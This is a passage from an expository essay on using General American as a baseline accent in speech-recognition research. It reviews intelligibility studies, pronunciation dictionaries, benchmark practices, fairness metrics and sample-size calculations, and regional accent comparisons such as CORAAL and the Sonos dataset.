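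Finally, phoneticians already use these accents for convenience without believing that they are uniform. *The Effect of Diverse Linguistic Experience on Second Language–Accented English Sentence Recognition* compares how well children and adults understand Midland, Spanish-accented and Korean-accented English against background sound. It calls the Midland dialect a "practical reference" because its sound system overlaps with those of other American dialects. It also says Midlanders pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, although only about one in five of the Midlanders in the first batch of Labov's survey did so. This discrepancy hardly matters in a comparison with a Korean accent, but it would matter a good deal in a comparison with speakers from Chicago, who mostly keep the two vowels apart.

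### Is General American easier to understand?

If everybody found General American easier to understand, that would be a reason to prefer it besides convenience. The main evidence comes from *Perception of dialect variation in noise* (Clopper and Bradlow, 2008), which tested how well listeners could make out the words in recorded sentences mixed with noise. The speakers were three men and three women from each of four groups: Northern, Southern, Mid-Atlantic and General American. The General American group combined people from the Midland, the West and New England. The listeners were Northerners, General American speakers, and "mobile" people who had lived in at least two dialect regions before they were 18.

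All three groups of listeners understood the General American talkers best and the Mid-Atlantic talkers worst. The differences were small in moderate noise and grew as the noise got worse. Even moderate noise made listeners poor at identifying where a talker came from, so an accent could affect how much they understood even when they couldn't place it.

The Northern listeners understood the General American talkers better than talkers from their own region. In *Talker versus dialect effects on speech intelligibility*, McCloy, Wright and Souza find it implausible that Northerners are simply more used to General American than to Northern speech. They think it more likely that General American had an advantage large enough to outweigh the listeners' familiarity with their own accent.

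They also point out several problems with the design. Before the test, everyone heard 12 practice sentences from General American talkers who were not in the test, so listeners got a short warm-up in that accent but not in the others. No Southern or Mid-Atlantic listeners took part, so nobody knows whether people from Philadelphia would also have found Mid-Atlantic talkers the hardest. With six talkers per group, one or two unusually clear voices could raise a whole accent's score, and the statistical analysis did not allow for that.

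Familiarity probably explains part of the result. *Cross-accent intelligibility of speech in noise* (Smith, Holmes-Elliott and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study in which Sumner and Samuel tested how New Yorkers and General American speakers processed words such as "baker" with and without the final "r". New Yorkers who dropped their own "r"s had no trouble with the General American version, but General American speakers had trouble with the New York one. Presumably the New Yorkers had heard a lot of General American on television, while the others had heard little New York speech.

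But familiarity from the media may not fully explain the Northern listeners' results. Smith and colleagues played sentences in noise to people from Glasgow and southern England, in their own accent or the other one. Long familiarity made the other accent easier to understand, but it was still harder than the listeners' own, even for Glaswegians hearing the southern English that British broadcasters use. If Americans are similar, hearing General American on television should make it nearly as easy for Northerners to understand as their own accent, but not easier. The results could then be due to a real advantage of the accent, the practice sentences, or the six people who spoke it.

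McCloy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of accent from that of individual voices. They recorded ten people from the Pacific Northwest, which is inside the usual General American area, and ten from the cities around the Great Lakes, and tested 28 listeners from the same two regions. Each sentence had five key words. In the loudest noise, listeners caught an average of 4.7 of them from the clearest talker and 2.6 from the least clear. The talkers' region made no significant difference. After the researchers adjusted for a dozen measures of pitch, loudness, speed and vowel quality, the Northwesterners were slightly easier to understand, which fits Clopper and Bradlow's finding. But the unadjusted scores leaned the other way, and with so many adjustments and only 20 talkers, the result could reflect chance differences among the people sampled.

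Other experiments have found different accents to be the most intelligible. Jacewicz and Fox (2014), in *The effects of dialect variation on speech intelligibility in a multitalker background*, had General American listeners pick out a man's sentences while two other people talked in the background. The listeners understood Southern men better than men with their own accent. Neither familiarity nor a built-in General American advantage would predict this result. Clopper and colleagues, in the study that assumed a standard baseline, found that students in Ohio recognised slightly more words from Northern women than from Midland women (67% against 64% on one word list and 74% against 71% on another).

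In *Regional Dialect Intelligibility Across the Lifespan*, Clopper and Wagner tested how well 325 visitors to a Midwestern science museum, aged 4 to 79, understood short phrases from TIMIT. Midland talkers were the easiest to understand, which the researchers attributed to their speech being the most standard, and New England talkers were the hardest. The phrases may have contributed to this result, because the researchers chose them to bring out regional features and used different ones for each region. The New Englanders had "greasy wash water" and "your dark suit", while the Midlanders had "his legs" and "long black hair". Still, Clopper and Bradlow had counted both groups as General American in 2008, so the gap between them casts some doubt on the idea that General American is especially clear.

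So the experiments don't establish that General American is inherently easier to understand. Even if it were easier for people, it might not be easier for software, which tends to do best on the accents in its training data. A low error rate on mainstream speech may just reflect that data, so it would be circular for a developer to cite it as a reason to collect more mainstream speech.

### What dictionary compilers have to decide

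Some speech technology has a fixed accent built in. Older recogniser designs need a pronunciation dictionary, which lists the sounds in each word, to convert the sounds picked out by the acoustic model into written words. Many developers have used Carnegie Mellon's free *CMUdict*. Its maintainers call it a dictionary of US English and warn that they expect errors and inconsistencies to remain. Kent State University's *CMU Pronouncing Dictionary* entry describes it as covering North American English, with over 100,000 words. Neither description names a particular accent.

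A shared pronunciation dictionary saves a lot of work. Two laboratories that use it will break "butterfly" into the same sounds, so they can combine their data and compare their mistakes sound by sound. Its compilers must first choose a list of sounds. *What is the VoxForge phoneset?* (kmaclean, 2010) lists the 39 in CMUdict, with an example of each. The vowel in "odd" is written AA, the one in "ought" is AO, and the one in "hurt" is ER, a single symbol that includes the "r".

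The separate symbols for "odd" and "ought" suit someone from Chicago but not someone from Oregon who uses the same vowel in both words. If the dictionary gives "caught" the AO vowel and developers train a recogniser on many Oregonians, the system will learn to associate the same sound with both AO and AA, which blurs the two categories. The developers could list a second pronunciation of "caught" with AA, but the system would then have to use context to distinguish it from "cot". They could also drop AO, which would suit the Oregonian but discard information that helps the system recognise the Chicagoan's speech.

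AmEPD, a later dictionary that builds on CMUdict, shows how compilers settle such questions. According to its description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it is a General American dictionary in which "Mary", "marry" and "merry" share a vowel, as do "morning" and "mourning", but "cot" and "caught" do not. Veatch thought these questions had no answers for General American. AmEPD's compiler answered them because a pronunciation dictionary has to give a pronunciation for each word, and another compiler could reasonably have answered differently.

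A dictionary can give more than one pronunciation for each word. Montreal Corpus Tools' *English (US) MFA dictionary v3.1.0* is for forced alignment, in which software matches a transcript to a recording to find when each sound begins and ends. According to its documentation, users can add pronunciations, which generally helps with different styles and dialects. Someone working with CORAAL could add "tes'" as a pronunciation of "test". The only restriction is that new entries must use sounds already in the dictionary's list, so the compilers' choice of sounds constrains users more than their choice of pronunciations does.

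### Marking a learner's pronunciation as wrong

L2-ARCTIC is a collection of recordings by people who learned English as a second language. Zhao, Sonsaat and colleagues (2018) built it for research on converting voices and accents and on detecting mispronunciations. The first release had ten speakers, whose first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic. According to Texas A&M's documentation, it now has 24 speakers and 27 hours of audio.

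Software first divided the recordings into the sounds that each sentence should contain. Human annotators then checked 3,599 of the sentences and left a label alone if the speaker had pronounced that sound correctly. If the speaker had used a different sound, the annotators wrote the "correct phoneme label", then the sound they heard, then "s" for substitution. They also marked missing and extra sounds. If a sound resembled an American one but deviated from the standard pronunciation, they added an asterisk. They recorded 14,098 substitutions, 3,420 deletions and 1,092 additions, or about five per sentence.

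General American serves here as the norm for what counts as correct, and a norm is necessary because software can't detect a mispronunciation without a specified target. A learner who wants to sound American may also be glad of a definite target. The norm lets annotators describe Korean and Spanish speakers' errors in the same terms.

The rules cause problems with pronunciations that are normal for some Americans. Suppose the label for the vowel in "caught" is AO, and a learner uses the vowel of "cot". Under a literal reading of the rules, this is a substitution error, but most people in the American West would pronounce the word the same way. The documentation has no rule for this merger of the two vowels, so a program trained on these labels might correct a learner for a pronunciation that is normal in California.

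A speech recogniser only has to identify the word "caught", whichever vowel the speaker uses. A scheme's usefulness for teaching pronunciation is therefore no evidence that transcription software needs a pronunciation norm.

### An American recogniser on Australian speech

In *Knowledge of accent differences can predict speech recognition errors*, Szalay, Shahin and colleagues used General American to predict which words a recogniser would get wrong. They tested two of Google's commercial recognisers, one for American and one for Australian English, on 64 speakers of each variety. The American recordings came from LibriSpeech, which has no accent labels, so phonetically trained native listeners checked that each speaker had a General American accent. The researchers chose 63 one-syllable words, three for each of 21 vowel classes, and scored each transcription as correct, incorrect or missing.

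The study tested an American and an Australian recogniser on speakers of both accents. Each outperformed the other on its own accent, so neither product was simply worse. The Australian recogniser also did better on the Australians than on the Americans. This largely rules out the possibility that the Australian recordings were just harder, which testing only the American recogniser would have left open.

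The fixed description of General American also let the researchers link the recogniser's errors to specific differences between the accents. Australians use two different vowels in "trap" and "bath", where Americans use one, and they don't pronounce the "r" in "start". The American recogniser had particular trouble with Australian words affected by these two kinds of difference. Smaller differences in vowel quality had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that developers could adapt an American system to Australian speech with a small set of recordings focused on the extra vowels and the missing "r"s.

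The evidence for separate causes is weaker than it sounds, because the words with a missing "r" nearly always differed in their vowels too. Google does not disclose its training data, and it may have trained the American recogniser on LibriSpeech, which would have given that system an unfair advantage on the American speakers. The researchers called the product "GenAm", but they could not check which American accents it was trained on.

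They also had to decide whether to treat the vowels in "cot" and "caught" as merged. In their table, they give "thought" words a separate American vowel, with the merged vowel in brackets as an alternative, and score them as having a single Australian equivalent. For an American with the merger, "thought" has the same vowel as "lot", which corresponds to several Australian vowels. Scored that way, three of the 63 words would move from the group the researchers expected to be easier to the one they expected to be harder. That is unlikely to overturn the result, but anyone repeating the study would need to know about the choice. In the introduction, they even contrast General American with Californian English, following an earlier test of automatic captions, although most linguists who use the term include the West.

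### Keeping the comparison group in its place

The main objection to this case is that, although mainstream Americans make a useful comparison group, their speech need not fill the training and test data or determine what counts as an error.

The studies with the most careful comparisons support the objection. Szalay and colleagues checked only whether the transcription contained the right word, so they treated neither accent as correct. McCloy and colleagues faced the "cot" and "caught" problem because their Great Lakes talkers had one more vowel than their Northwestern talkers. For measures that the extra vowel would distort, such as how crowded a person's vowels were, they compared each talker with others from the same region instead of using one region as the standard for the other.

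Both teams also used equal numbers of speakers from each accent rather than matching the population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a 20-hour test set that mirrors the population will contain one hour of its speech, perhaps from only a handful of people. One unusually clear or unclear voice could then change the group's error rate considerably, as it could in the listening experiments. A company may still want population shares to estimate how often its customers overall will see mistakes. But to measure the gap between mainstream speakers and a smaller group, it needs far more of that group's speech than a proportional sample would contain.

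## The case against a single reference accent

Critics of a single reference accent object to treating one group's speech as ordinary English and everyone else's as a departure from it, which they think speech researchers often do without noticing. They mostly accept that researchers need to measure gaps between groups.

### Standard language ideology

The criticism draws on "standard language ideology", which Rosina Lippi-Green (2004) defined in *Language ideology and language prejudice* as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language". In her account, schools, the media and the courts promote this bias. An ideology in this sense is a set of beliefs that feels like common sense and ranks ways of talking and the people who use them.

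In *The standard language myth*, a chapter from her 1997 book *English with an Accent*, Lippi-Green compares standard American English to a unicorn. Most people could draw a unicorn, and their drawings would be similar, because people learn from a shared culture what one should look like. Dictionaries have the same problem. Merriam-Webster's pronunciation editor said in 1993 that usage decides what is acceptable, and he collected that usage from talk shows, news and weather reports. The editors promised to include every variant that educated speakers use, but few entries had three or more pronunciations. Lippi-Green concluded that the editors must have had a very narrow idea of who is educated. She accepted that a dictionary may need one social group as its model, and objected only to calling the choice objective.

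Her best evidence comes from Dennis Preston, who asked 76 white undergraduates from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington by how correct their English was. Mississippi came last, and the students agreed about it more than about anywhere else. Among the places they rated highly, they agreed most about Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Preston published this in 1989, a few years before Labov's team found the Northern Cities Shift in much of Michigan and along Wisconsin's lake shore. So the students gave high marks to places where many people's vowels were far from the American average. They heard no recordings, so their rankings reflect the reputations of those places.

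Lippi-Green preferred the term "mainstream US English", or MUSE, because the opposite of "standard" is too easily "substandard". Metzger and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their comparison group. But Lippi-Green defines mainstream speakers socially, as people who rely on formal schooling and whom other Americans perceive as well-off or as living in the Midwest, the Far West and parts of the East. Her definition doesn't mention vowels, so a researcher couldn't use it to decide whether a recording is mainstream.

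*Language subordination*, a chapter from the book's 2023 edition, also argues that both people in a conversation have to work at understanding, but a listener who thinks the speaker's accent is wrong can refuse to do their share and then blame the speaker. The chapter cites a 2003 study in which Lindemann paired native English speakers with Korean students. Communication succeeded when the native speaker had a neutral or positive attitude to the Korean accent. When the attitude was negative, a third of the attempts failed, and the participants rated even the successful ones as failures.

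A recogniser has no attitudes towards accents, but it also can't make an extra effort to understand an unfamiliar one. If its training has not prepared it for someone's accent, that person has to make all the effort, by repeating themselves or changing how they talk.

### Choosing data as language policy

*Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) applies the linguist Bernard Spolsky's term "language management" to speech recognition. Spolsky used it for efforts to influence how people use language or what they believe about it. A government manages language when it decides which language schools will teach in, and a company can manage language without a written policy. Markl and McNulty argue that developers do so when they choose whose recordings go into the training and test data, because this determines whose speech the product can handle.

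Ruha Benjamin published an account in 2019 of a conversation at Apple about Siri. In 2015, a speech researcher there asked why the company was developing Siri for Singaporean English but had not made African American English (AAE) a priority. The supervisor answered, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." If this one former employee's recollection is accurate, somebody had considered AAE speakers and decided they were not worth the investment.

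Most choices of data are less deliberate. Many of the speakers in TIMIT worked for Texas Instruments in Dallas, probably because they were easy to recruit. The designers of TIMIT and Switchboard made room for regional accents but gave no priority to ethnic diversity. The same was true of CallHome, a collection of 120 half-hour phone calls between friends and relatives who grew up in the United States. Markl and McNulty don't blame the designers much, because the designers were making research tools in the 1980s and 1990s and could hardly have expected people to test new systems on them thirty years later. But researchers who use the same recordings as benchmarks in the 2020s are choosing to do so.

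When companies train on their customers' recordings, the data can represent only people who already use the product. This limit applies even to the training material that a Google team described in 2018 as "representative voice search data". Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) point out in *Speaking of accent* that the problem can reinforce itself. If a product works badly for an accent, fewer people with that accent will use it, so the company will collect fewer recordings from which to improve it.

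An engineer who downloads LibriSpeech can end up changing how people speak English without intending to. Prinos and colleagues cite Halcyon Lawrence, a speaker of Caribbean English, who found that a voice navigation system understood her only when she imitated a white American accent. Markl (2025) goes further in *Defining language and managing its use*, arguing that speech technologies are themselves a form of language management, for instance when employers use them to monitor how call-centre staff talk. That argument would still apply if every benchmark had a perfect mix of accents.

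Markl and McNulty doubt that companies will fix the problem, since small or poor communities are rarely attractive markets. They want developers to treat speech data as public infrastructure and to design it with the people who speak the variety. The governments of Iceland and Estonia have already overseen the development of open resources for their languages. No national government has AAE or Appalachian English as its main language, so someone else would have to pay for resources for those varieties.

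### What developers test on

Metzger and colleagues tried to infer the field's unwritten policy from the benchmarks developers choose. They reviewed ten technical reports covering 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, since systems in the same family sometimes shared a report. They counted each use of a dataset to test recognition as one evaluation, for a total of 61.

Only 12 of the 61 used a dataset designed to cover a range of English accents. Of the 24 benchmark families in the reports, 7 were designed this way. Four of the ten reports used no such dataset. Nine of the ten used LibriSpeech or its multilingual successor. The exception, Meta's report on SeamlessM4T, used only Fleurs, a multilingual collection. Metzger and colleagues inspected the English in it and judged it to be mainstream American.

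These figures depend on what counts as considering accents. OpenAI tested Whisper on CORAAL, but the survey doesn't count it as an accent-diverse dataset. Including it would raise the totals to 13 of 61 and 8 of 24. The seven datasets that qualify mostly contain accents from different countries, or the English of people who learned it as a second language. One consists of meetings among mostly non-native speakers, and two of company earnings calls. A developer could test a system on all seven and still not know how well it works for people from Alabama or for speakers of AAE. The survey also covers only published tests, and companies may run others privately.

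Metzger and colleagues call this pattern an implicit language policy. No publisher, regulator or professional body tells developers which benchmarks to use, but their choices are regular enough to reveal a norm. Under this norm, developers always test mainstream American speech, often in several settings, from audiobooks to phone calls. They test other accents sometimes, and usually in fewer settings.

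They also explain how the norm could do harm. Developers often have some aim other than better English transcripts, such as covering a thousand languages or adding new tasks, and they run the standard benchmarks only to check that English hasn't become much worse. Programmers call this a regression test. If the benchmark contains mainstream speech, developers will notice when a change has damaged transcripts for mainstream speakers, but they may release a system that has become much worse for everyone else. This can happen even if nobody is prejudiced about accents. If the argument is right, a later system that does worse than an earlier one should usually show a larger setback for the worst-served accent than for the mainstream one. Metzger and colleagues broadly confirmed this in their own test of the 16 systems.

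### Papers that don't name the accent

Prinos and colleagues looked for similar assumptions in how researchers write. They collected 22 papers from 2022 that discussed accent or dialect in speech recognition, and two people coded each one.

Six of the papers described some speakers as having no accent. One asked people to rate recordings from "no accent/negligible accent" to "very strong accent". Twenty papers assumed a default accent, but only three said what it was. One of these, on French, treated Parisian speech as the closest to the standard. Another treated the English of California as more standard than that of Georgia. Readers of the other 17 had to infer the default, perhaps from the training recordings. One paper attributed a 64% error rate partly to its participants' accents without saying which accent would have produced a lower rate.

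The papers also treated accent as a property of the speaker alone. Thirteen never mentioned anyone listening to the speech. Only one described the accent background of the people who had labelled its recordings. It called them "thirteen native American speakers", presumably meaning native speakers of American English.

This matters for scoring because people write the reference transcripts. Suppose a speaker says "col'" for "cold" and a transcriber unfamiliar with the accent writes "coal". A recogniser that correctly outputs "cold" is then marked wrong, and one that trains on the transcript learns the transcriber's mistake. Collecting more recordings from the same speakers won't solve this if the same people transcribe them. Prinos and colleagues infer the problem from the fact that listeners do best with familiar accents. They did not count transcription errors in any corpus, so the size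 of the problem is unknown.

Their percentages cannot represent the whole field either. They searched only the libraries of two publishers, the IEEE and the ACM, which leaves out Interspeech, one of the main speech conferences. Just eight of the 22 papers were directly about improving recognition algorithms. The rest covered subjects such as speech therapy, video captions and voice assistants.

Prinos and colleagues' main recommendation is easy to follow. Researchers should name their speakers' accents, even when everyone in the study is a well-off white Midwesterner, and say so when they don't know what those accents are. This extends the linguist Emily Bender's advice that researchers always name the language they work on, including when it is English. Studies of General American would gain from a more specific description, since readers can't tell from the label alone whether the speakers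 merge "cot" and "caught".

### Scores without a mainstream baseline

The simplest alternative to a single reference accent is to publish the error rate for every group and let readers compare them. Markl and McNulty point out that if Koenecke and colleagues had reported one error rate for all their speakers in 2020, readers might have blamed the high number on the conversational recordings and never noticed the difference between Black and white speakers.

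People use benchmarks to rank systems, but a table of error rates for each accent doesn't determine a ranking. One solution is to rank systems by their error rate on the group they serve worst. Suppose 90% of users speak the majority accent and 10% speak another. System A has error rates of 4% and 20% for the two groups, and system B has 6% and 12%. System A has the better overall average, 5.6% to 6.6%, but system B ranks first on the worst-served group. To overtake it there, system A's developer would have to reduce the 20% error rate on the minority accent.

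Another option is to compare each group with the average for the whole dataset. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the usual formula:

relative error = 100 × (group's error rate − overall error rate) ÷ overall error rate

When each group's error rate is compared with the overall average, the mix of speakers in the dataset becomes the reference. Suppose a system gets 5% of words wrong for one group and 15% for another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the speakers, the overall rate is 6%, and the group's error rate is 150% above it. If the second group makes up half, the overall rate is 10%, and its error rate is only 50% above it, even though the system and the 10-point gap between the groups haven't changed. A well-described comparison group is therefore better than an average for comparing results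 across datasets.

### Test sets built across varieties

Critics also want test sets with a wider range of speakers, and several now exist. The Edinburgh corpus, EdAcc, has almost 40 hours of video calls between friends who speak English as a first or second language, with a profile of each speaker's linguistic background. Earnings-22 has 119 hours of earnings calls from companies around the world. *Accents in Speech Recognition through the Lens of a World Englishes Evaluation* introduced Earnings-22 because researchers had no standard benchmark for accented speech, and found that the accuracy of commercial systems varied with the company's country of origin. But that country is a rough guide to how a company's executives talk, since a firm in Germany may have an American finance director.

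Fair-Speech is more relevant to American English. It contains 56 hours of smart-speaker commands, which 593 paid participants gave in their own words. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background, but not their accent or region. The dataset can therefore show whether a system works less well for Black Americans, but not whether it works less well for Southerners.

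Herron and colleagues used Fair-Speech to show how easily a varied test set can mislead. They ran three recognisers on it and first compared speakers one trait at a time. Men appeared to have about twice the error rate of women. People aged 31 to 45 did worse than every other age group, even though voices change little in middle age. Native English speakers did slightly worse than average, while speakers of several other first languages did better.

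The men in Fair-Speech were far more likely than the women to be African American, so the comparison by gender was partly a comparison by race. Herron and colleagues therefore compared groups that were alike on every recorded trait except one. The effects of age and gender disappeared, but all three recognisers still did worse for Black speakers. When the researchers divided native English speakers by ethnicity, only the Black speakers were consistently harder to recognise, which explains why the systems had done worse than expected on native speakers as a whole.

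A test set needs enough information about its speakers for researchers to separate one trait from another. Researchers also have to decide which differences between speakers to remove. If everyone reads the same sentences, the test isolates pronunciation, but it will understate how often a recogniser fails a group whose everyday grammar differs from that of the sentences. Herron and colleagues accept either removing or keeping such differences, provided that the design fits the research question.

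They also recommend excluding outlying speakers, which is riskier. They removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, reasoning that something peculiar to those individuals was probably responsible. Some had average error rates above 100%, which could well be due to faulty recordings but could also mean that the recogniser couldn't cope with their accents at all. A study of fairness shouldn't discard those speakers without listening to their recordings first.

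### How many speakers a comparison needs

Researchers often average over recordings when they should average over people. In a group of ten speakers, for example, one might contribute 100 recordings with a 40% error rate, while the other nine contribute 10 recordings each with a 10% error rate. The group's error rate is about 26% averaged over recordings, but 13% if each speaker has equal weight. The second figure describes the group better, because the first mostly reflects one speaker. Recordings of the same person also tend to resemble each other, so a thousand recordings of ten people provide much less evidence about an accent than one recording each from a thousand people.

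Herron and colleagues work out how many speakers each group needs for a reliable comparison:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the gap the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates among speakers in the same group. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real gap. The figure 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ.

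For a gap of 10 percentage points and a spread of 15 points between speakers, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 100, or about 35 speakers per group. For a gap of 2 points, the last number is 4 instead of 100, and the answer is about 880. A gap one fifth the size takes 25 times as many people. (Herron and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in one direction only, but their answer of 35 fits a two-sided test. A one-sided test would need about 28 and 700 speakers.)

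Recording each person for longer doesn't remove the need for many speakers. It makes each speaker's error rate more precise, but the speakers still differ from one another. Even if Fair-Speech's 593 speakers fell into two equal groups, the smallest gap researchers could reliably detect would be about 3.5 points at the same 15-point spread. Dividing them by ethnicity, gender and age leaves far fewer in each group. Fewer speakers are needed if they are more alike. With a spread of 5 points, about 100 speakers per group would be enough to detect a 2-point gap, so tests on short, clear sentences may need fewer people than tests on conversation.

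Scoring by the worst-served group is especially unreliable when groups are small. ALLSSTAR, one of the collections that Metzger and colleagues used, has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per background. Suppose a recogniser worked equally well for all 21 groups, and error rates for individual speakers had a standard deviation of 15 points. The worst group's measured error rate would typically be about 13 points above the true rate by chance. The spread is probably smaller for ALLSSTAR's read sentences, but picking the worst of many small groups will still exaggerate the gap. Testing more recognisers on the same five people doesn't help, because any peculiarities in their voices will affect every result.

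The comparison group needs enough speakers too. Metzger and colleagues object to mainstream American English only as the default content of benchmarks, and they use it as the control in seven of their eight sets of recordings. But one of the seven, the unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC, contained no native speakers of English, so a member of the team recorded a single sample to serve as the control. The mainstream error rate for that set therefore comes from one recording of one person and cannot show how much mainstream speakers differ from each other.

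## Whether regional American accents differ enough to matter

A loosely defined baseline does little harm if recognisers handle all mainstream regional accents about equally well. If they handle some accents worse than others, any gap depends partly on where the comparison group grew up. Published results are mixed. Tests on interviews have found regional differences of several points, but these nearly vanish when people read out short commands.

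### General American beside Alabama, California and Michigan

Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, compared Microsoft's Bing Speech with YouTube's automatic captions on four accents, including General American. They chose accents that sounded unlike each other. Ngueajio and Washington (2022), in *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, break down the 39 speakers as 11 from Alabama, 8 from California, 8 from Michigan and 12 labelled General American. All the speakers read the same passage, "Comma Gets a Cure".

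YouTube's error rates differed reliably between the four accents, and General American had the lowest. Bing's error rates also differed, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence that Bing was equally accurate for all four accents. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study with eight people per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more.

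The YouTube result is not good evidence that General American is an easier accent, because of who the 12 speakers were. Their recordings came from the International Dialects of English Archive (IDEA), an online collection of accents. According to IDEA's *General American* page, voice and speech professionals who teach this kind of accent made all of the recordings on it. The page offers them as examples of what such professionals "recommend as a non-regional style of American English". It now has 15 readers, including the archive's executive editor, who added *General American 14* (Meier, 2025) eight years after the study.

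The study compared General American speakers who had voice training with other speakers who presumably had none. A voice teacher with an Alabama accent might have got excellent captions too. Ngueajio and Washington also suspect that professional delivery helped the General American group. The archive has dozens of other speakers whose accents could count as General American, and using them would have avoided the problem.

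The averages for Alabama, California and Michigan may also partly reflect race, because YouTube did best on white speakers. Those three groups included 13 white speakers, 8 African Americans, 4 people of mixed race and 1 Native American. Nobody recorded the race of the General American readers.

Tatman and Kasten's category is closest to the broadcasters' definition of General American, whereas most linguists who use the term would include Californians. The study therefore can't show whether ordinary General American speakers from different regions get equally good captions.

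Another study from the same year, *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), used untrained speakers. Tatman collected videos of 80 people from California, Georgia, New England, Scotland and New Zealand taking part in an online "accent challenge", in which they read a list of words and said where they came from. The captions were least accurate for the Scots, and Ngueajio and Washington report that they were next least accurate for the New Zealanders. They were therefore more accurate for all three American regions, even though the recogniser had no sentence context to help it with single words. But accuracy may still have differed among the American regions.

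### A gap of 5.6 points or 18.8

*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compares African American English with mainstream speech. It also reports how much error rates varied by region within each group, so one can calculate how much the choice of baseline changes the gap between them.

Chang and colleagues tested four models, all released by 2022: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R. These models are self-supervised, meaning they first learn the patterns of speech from large amounts of untranscribed audio. Chang and colleagues froze each model after that stage and trained a recogniser on top of it, using 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. They also trained a recogniser without a self-supervised model to see how much the first stage helped.

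They then ran the recognisers, without further training, on two sets of interviews. One was the part of CORAAL recorded in Princeville, Rochester and Washington. The other came from the Nationwide Speech Project, Clopper and Pisoni's corpus of white speakers aged 18 to 25, ten from each of six regions. The team matched 922 clips from each set by clip length and the speaker's age and gender.

WavLM did best, with an error rate of 28.1% on CORAAL and 21.3% on the Nationwide interviews. The rates for wav2vec 2.0 were 52.8% and 37.2%. Without a self-supervised model, they were 74.8% and 65.3%. These figures are now dated, and the recognisers were weak on conversation even for mainstream speakers. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, the same four models got only 3.4% to 6.8% of words wrong.

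Pooling the four models, the lowest regional error rate in the Nationwide interviews was 27.5%, for the Midland, and the highest was 34.5%, for the Mid-Atlantic. Within CORAAL, the rates ran from 40.1% in Rochester to 46.3% in Princeville. A researcher who had only one place from each corpus could have reported any of these gaps:

| CORAAL site | Gap from the Midland (27.5%) | Gap from the Mid-Atlantic (34.5%) |
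|---|---|---|
| Rochester (40.1%) | 12.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Princeville (46.3%) | 18.8 points | 11.8 points |

On the same recognisers, the gap between AAE and mainstream American speech depends on which regions are compared. It is 5.6 points (16% in relative terms) between Rochester and the Mid-Atlantic, and 18.8 points (68%) between Princeville and the Midland. Changing only the mainstream region, from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midland, widens the gap by 7 points, which more than doubles it for Rochester.

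The gap has the same direction in all four cells, and even the hardest mainstream region had a lower error rate than the easiest CORAAL site. Chang and colleagues also point out that the average gap between the two corpora, 12.5 points, was larger than the range within either. In this test, then, the choice of region affected the size of the gap but could not have eliminated it.

The 7-point range between mainstream regions may be due to chance, though. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of six groups of only ten people each. If individual error rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points, which would not be surprising for conversation, a range that wide would be typical even if the recognisers handled all six regions equally well.

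The CORAAL range is also uncertain because recording quality and language use both differ between the corpus's locations, as Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) found in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They call this problem "confounding by provenance". Princeville's higher error rate may therefore reflect the recordings as well as its speakers' dialect features.

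Recording quality also differs between the two corpora. Clopper and Pisoni recorded their speakers in a sound-attenuated booth, and software that estimates audio quality gave the matched clips an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for CORAAL. The difference may have widened all four gaps in the table, but it doesn't explain why the choice of mainstream region changes them.

### Six regions asking for music

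The best evidence that region matters little comes from a much larger group of speakers. For *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (2024), Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues had 1,038 people read requests to a music player, such as "play louder" or "play the song Abbey Road". Native speakers came from the South, the West, the Inland North, New England, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midland. Two other groups, labelled Asian and LatinX, lived in the United States but had grown up abroad with another first language. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes the participants as paid amateurs, so trained delivery should not be a problem.

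The test set has between 43 and 111 speakers from each American region, compared with ten in the Nationwide Speech Project. Sekkat and colleagues adapted wav2vec 2.0 to the task with about 30 hours of commands from other participants, and the resulting recogniser had a word error rate of 2.5%. On their main score, "exact match", 89% of requests succeeded, meaning that the system identified the right action and every detail, such as the artist.

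Speakers from every American region had about three times the Asian group's odds of success (successes divided by failures), while the LatinX group's odds were only 15% higher than the Asian group's. If the Asian group had succeeded 75% of the time, three times its odds would be a success rate of 90%, and odds ratios of 2.8 and 3.2 for two regions would be success rates of about 89% and 91%. The American regions must therefore have had similar success rates.

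The significance tests used the Asian group as the reference, so they show that each region differed from that group, but not whether regions such as the South and the West differed from each other. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) nevertheless merged all six regions into a single "Native" category in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, partly because earlier studies of the dataset had found little difference between them.

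One result does suggest a regional difference. Sekkat and colleagues knew the ethnicity of only 98 speakers, and in that subset the Mid-Atlantic group had 0.6 times the odds of success of the Inland North group. About three quarters of the Mid-Atlantic recordings in the subset were from African Americans, compared with about half of those from the Inland North. Sekkat and colleagues report that the Mid-Atlantic result remained after they adjusted for ethnicity. But they treated recordings from the same speaker as independent, which makes the evidence from 98 people look stronger than it is. In the full test set, the Mid-Atlantic group did about as well as the other regions.

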